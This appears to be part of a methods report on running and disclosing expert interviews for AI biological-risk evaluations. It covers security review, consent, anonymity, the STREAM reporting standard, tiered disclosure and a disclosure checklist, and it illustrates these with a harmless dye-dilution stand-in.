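A project needs an ethics review and a security review before the first interview. An ethics board protects the participants, but its members may not know whether the findings could help an attacker. A security reviewer should therefore read the threat models and the draft questions, and have the authority to remove any of them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) recommends ethics review and an expert advisory board for trials with people, and both make sense for interviews too.

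Interviewers can learn a lot by asking about harmless stand-in topics. For example, a practitioner who explains how a mistake spread through a set of dye dilutions shows how they trace faults. The note that links the stand-in to the real procedure is the sensitive part, so the evaluator should store it separately from the transcript.

If no stand-in is suitable, the interviewer can limit the questions. If the evaluator only wants to rank obstacles by how serious they are, the interviewer can ask "How many attempts did the last beginner need?" and leave out "What did they change?", which would reveal the remedy. An answer key has to include remedies, but only for the obstacles that will become test questions.

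Separate teams can interview people about different stages of the work and pass general findings to one coordinator. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that panels on biological risk need biosecurity experts, biological-weapons experts and biodefence practitioners. This variety improves the estimates, but putting everyone in one discussion combines knowledge that is safer apart. When the teams are separate, none of them may notice a problem caused by how two stages fit together, so the coordinator has to look for such problems.

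The teams should keep recordings and transcripts encrypted on computers without an internet connection, and log who opens them. They should store the list linking code names to people separately. Nobody should paste a transcript into a commercial AI model for a summary unless the security reviewer has approved that system. The project also needs a deletion date, although it may have to keep the coded findings longer than the recordings so that an outsider can check them.

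Restricting access can weaken quality control. OpenAI checked the automated grader for its long-form biological questions against one trusted biosecurity expert, so anything that expert overlooked could have affected every model's score. Adding a second cleared expert would make the check much better and increase the risk only modestly.

Interviewers also need a rule for when to stop, because the interview guide asks practitioners to tell a whole story with few interruptions, and someone may volunteer sensitive details. If a practitioner names a dangerous agent or starts explaining how to make a harmful procedure work, the interviewer should stop the recording and change the subject. The interviewer should also do this when unsure. They write down only the time and the fact that they stopped, and the security reviewer decides what to do with the recording. Teams can rehearse this with the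 dye exercise by treating the advice on mixing as forbidden and checking whether the interviewer stops the technician in time.

Before publication, someone outside the project should read the whole draft alongside the project's earlier publications, because pieces that are harmless alone can be harmful together. Lewis and colleagues suggest considering how much the information would help both good and bad actors, then disclosing it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish point out that telling one key researcher can sometimes secure nearly all the benefit of an idea while avoiding most of the risk. For example, if an interviewee finds a fault in a developer's test, a private message to the developer may be enough.

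### Consent, anonymity and duties to employers

Practitioners can't give meaningful consent if they don't know where their answers might go. The consent form should name the organisations that may see the transcript, including any AI developer or government agency, and state how long the project will keep it. It should also give a deadline for withdrawing, because the team can't easily remove an answer from a finished test.

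Removing someone's name may not make them anonymous, because only one person may fit a description such as "a technician who has run the dye practical at a northern university for six years and previously worked in defence". Reporting ranges for the whole group, such as "four technicians with 3 to 12 years' experience", protects people better. McCaslin and colleagues allow developers to leave out details that would probably identify individual graders, and the same exception should apply to interviewees.

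Experts are still bound by any duty of confidentiality when they take part anonymously. Some have signed confidentiality agreements with an employer, hold security clearances, or work under export controls, which can restrict sharing technical knowledge with foreign citizens. Organizers should send the topics in advance so that experts can check with their employer or a lawyer. Experts should also be free to skip a question without explanation, since the reason might reveal confidential information.

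These rules can affect who takes part. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate good reporting with an invented example in which a developer explains that it has no human baseline because US export rules would have limited participants to "US persons" and required approvals taking 6 to 12 months. Giving the reason lets readers judge whether it justifies the missing baseline.

### What secrecy costs

In June 2025, Epoch AI reviewed what eight AI companies had published about their biological evaluations. It found no information from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek on whether they had done any. The other four had published some results, but except for well-documented public question sets, they often described their tests too vaguely for readers to tell what the tests measured.

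In Anthropic's written planning trial of Claude Opus 4, for example, people with only the internet scored 25%. The threshold for significant additional risk was five times that baseline, or 125%, but the system card did not specify whether a score could exceed 100%. Anthropic had shared more than most, and publishing the grading rubric might have helped an attacker, but it could have safely published the highest possible score.

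Epoch AI concluded that information hazards probably didn't fully explain such omissions. It noted that companies have an incentive to test too little or underreport their findings, because alarming results can lead to costly restrictions. It didn't show that any company had done this, and it largely agreed with Anthropic's decision to add protections as a precaution. But it objected that outsiders had to take the companies' word for most of the evidence.

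The review is over a year old, and companies have published more since. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published or updated fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits, or clear rules about who decides.

Evaluators can reduce the cost of secrecy by giving different readers different amounts of detail. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes three levels:

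- The public would see the research question, the general method, the participants' expertise, safe example tasks, the main findings and the study's limitations.
- Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers, would also see full threat models, detailed methods and a detailed interpretation of the results.
- Only those with a direct need would see private question sets, training data and specific weaknesses in a model.

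In an interview study, the participants' backgrounds and the general form of the questions would be public, but the combined list of obstacles and remedies would belong in the most restricted group.

The forum would let some of these decisions depend on the results, since an alarming finding may be too dangerous to publish. That is sensible for findings, but evaluators should decide before the test how much of the method to publish. If they describe their methods fully only when the results are reassuring, the public record will make models look safer than they are. The forum reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because others need to check that claim and the details are less likely to be hazardous.

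### The STREAM standard

In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies beforehand. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Part of the report | Criteria | What the developer should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | 3 | The threat model, which scores would show that the ability is present or absent, and an example question with an answer |
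| Test design and grading | 9 | The number and format of questions, who wrote and checked the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
| Capability elicitation | 3 | The model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and computing limits |
| Performance | 3 | Average or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | The experts' number, qualifications, recruitment, scores, time, resources and incentives, or a reason for having no human baseline and another point of comparison |
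| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, expected improvements, the time available for review, and any notable disagreement |

Not every criterion applies to every test. For example, the criteria for automated graders and missing baselines don't apply to a test with human graders and a human baseline, which leaves 23 criteria. A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for including the minimum. All the information must be in the report itself, so a developer can't rely on readers to find an expert baseline in the benchmark's original paper.

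The developer can redact dangerous parts of an example question, as long as readers can still see how complex it is. If the mixing error in the dye exercise were sensitive, the published question might be: "A student's last three readings are low by [redacted]. Name the likely cause and the quickest reliable remedy." Readers could still see that the question requires a diagnosis and isn't multiple choice.

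If details are too sensitive to publish even in part, the developer can show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report. The criterion then counts as met. This is a good compromise, but readers have to trust the outside body, and a bare "we reviewed the withheld material" is almost worthless. The body should state which documents its reviewers saw, what they checked, how long they had, and whether they were free to report objections.

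Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports predated STREAM and were among the most detailed of their time. Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were partly or fully met by one or more reports. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, fully describing how evaluators had drawn out the model's abilities, and stating what would have disproved the conclusion. All three researchers had helped write STREAM. Applying it required some judgement, so they sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalising them.

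They also give an example of how a harmless detail, the question format, can change the meaning of a result. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one right answer per question. When SecureBio tested both models in its stricter format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier version may have hidden the improvement. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended one. Still, a reader unaware of the difference could easily have concluded that the newer model was no more capable.

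STREAM measures only how well developers report their tests, so a thoroughly documented bad test can earn full marks. It also covers very little of the interviewing behind a test. In one of its sample answers, eight biosecurity experts agree, after three rounds of a modified Delphi process, that scores above 65% would be highly concerning. The example gives their professional backgrounds, but not whether any of them had recently done laboratory work or how much they disagreed at first. An evaluator who relies on expert elicitation has to report these details too.

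### The NTI–Concordia AI working group

In 2026, NTI and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, set up a working group to make biological evaluations easier to compare between organisations and countries. SecureBio provides technical advice. The group's founding document lists four expected products: a shared research agenda, a classification of evaluations, a reporting template, and an exercise in which participants use the same finding to make decisions about safeguards and release. Evaluators can't yet use these as guidance.

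The group invites its members and doesn't publish their names. Its meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may not reveal who said what. NTI stresses that the rule covers only attribution and doesn't permit anyone to disclose restricted information, even without names. Participants may discuss only lawfully public material, at a general level, and the group checks its drafts against these limits before circulating them.

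These restrictions make it easier for evaluators from different countries to meet, but they prevent the group from examining the unpublished methods that Epoch AI could not judge. The group won't certify tests or audit companies. It may be most useful for reaching agreement on what everyone should publish. NTI acknowledges that good reporting can show that two evaluators used different procedures, but can't establish that their tests measure the same ability.

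### A disclosure checklist for expert elicitation

A project team can describe its elicitation in half a page without revealing sensitive findings. The example answers below come from an imaginary study of the dye exercise.

| Question | Example of a sufficient answer |
|---|---|
| How did the project find its experts? | "We contacted 30 teaching laboratories and asked interviewees for further names. Fourteen people took part, including five from the same university." |
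| What recent hands-on experience did they have? | "Nine had prepared the dilutions within the past year. Nobody had adapted the exercise to a new instrument." |
| What general form did the questions take? | "We asked about a recent failure, what the person noticed, and what a chemistry graduate would have done. We set limits on questions about remedies." |
| Where did the experts disagree? | "Eight thought poor mixing was the main obstacle and four thought it was pipetting. Two had no view. We tested both." |
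| What conflicts of interest did they have? | "Two had advised the model's developer. Leaving out their answers did not change the ranking of obstacles." |
| What did the project withhold, and who checked it? | "We withheld the remedies and 12 test questions. Two reviewers from another institution read all of them and disputed one answer, which we removed." |

A project can describe its recruitment briefly. NTI gives the number of experts it consulted for its horizon scan, their sectors and the period of the interviews in one sentence. The project should collect information on experience and conflicts of interest during recruitment, because the experts may be hard to reach later.

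Evaluators should disclose their interests too. SecureBio, which tests models before developers release them, has published principles for its independence and transparency that build on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. For an elicitation project, the disclosure should state who paid for the interviews and whether the funder could change the questions or block publication.
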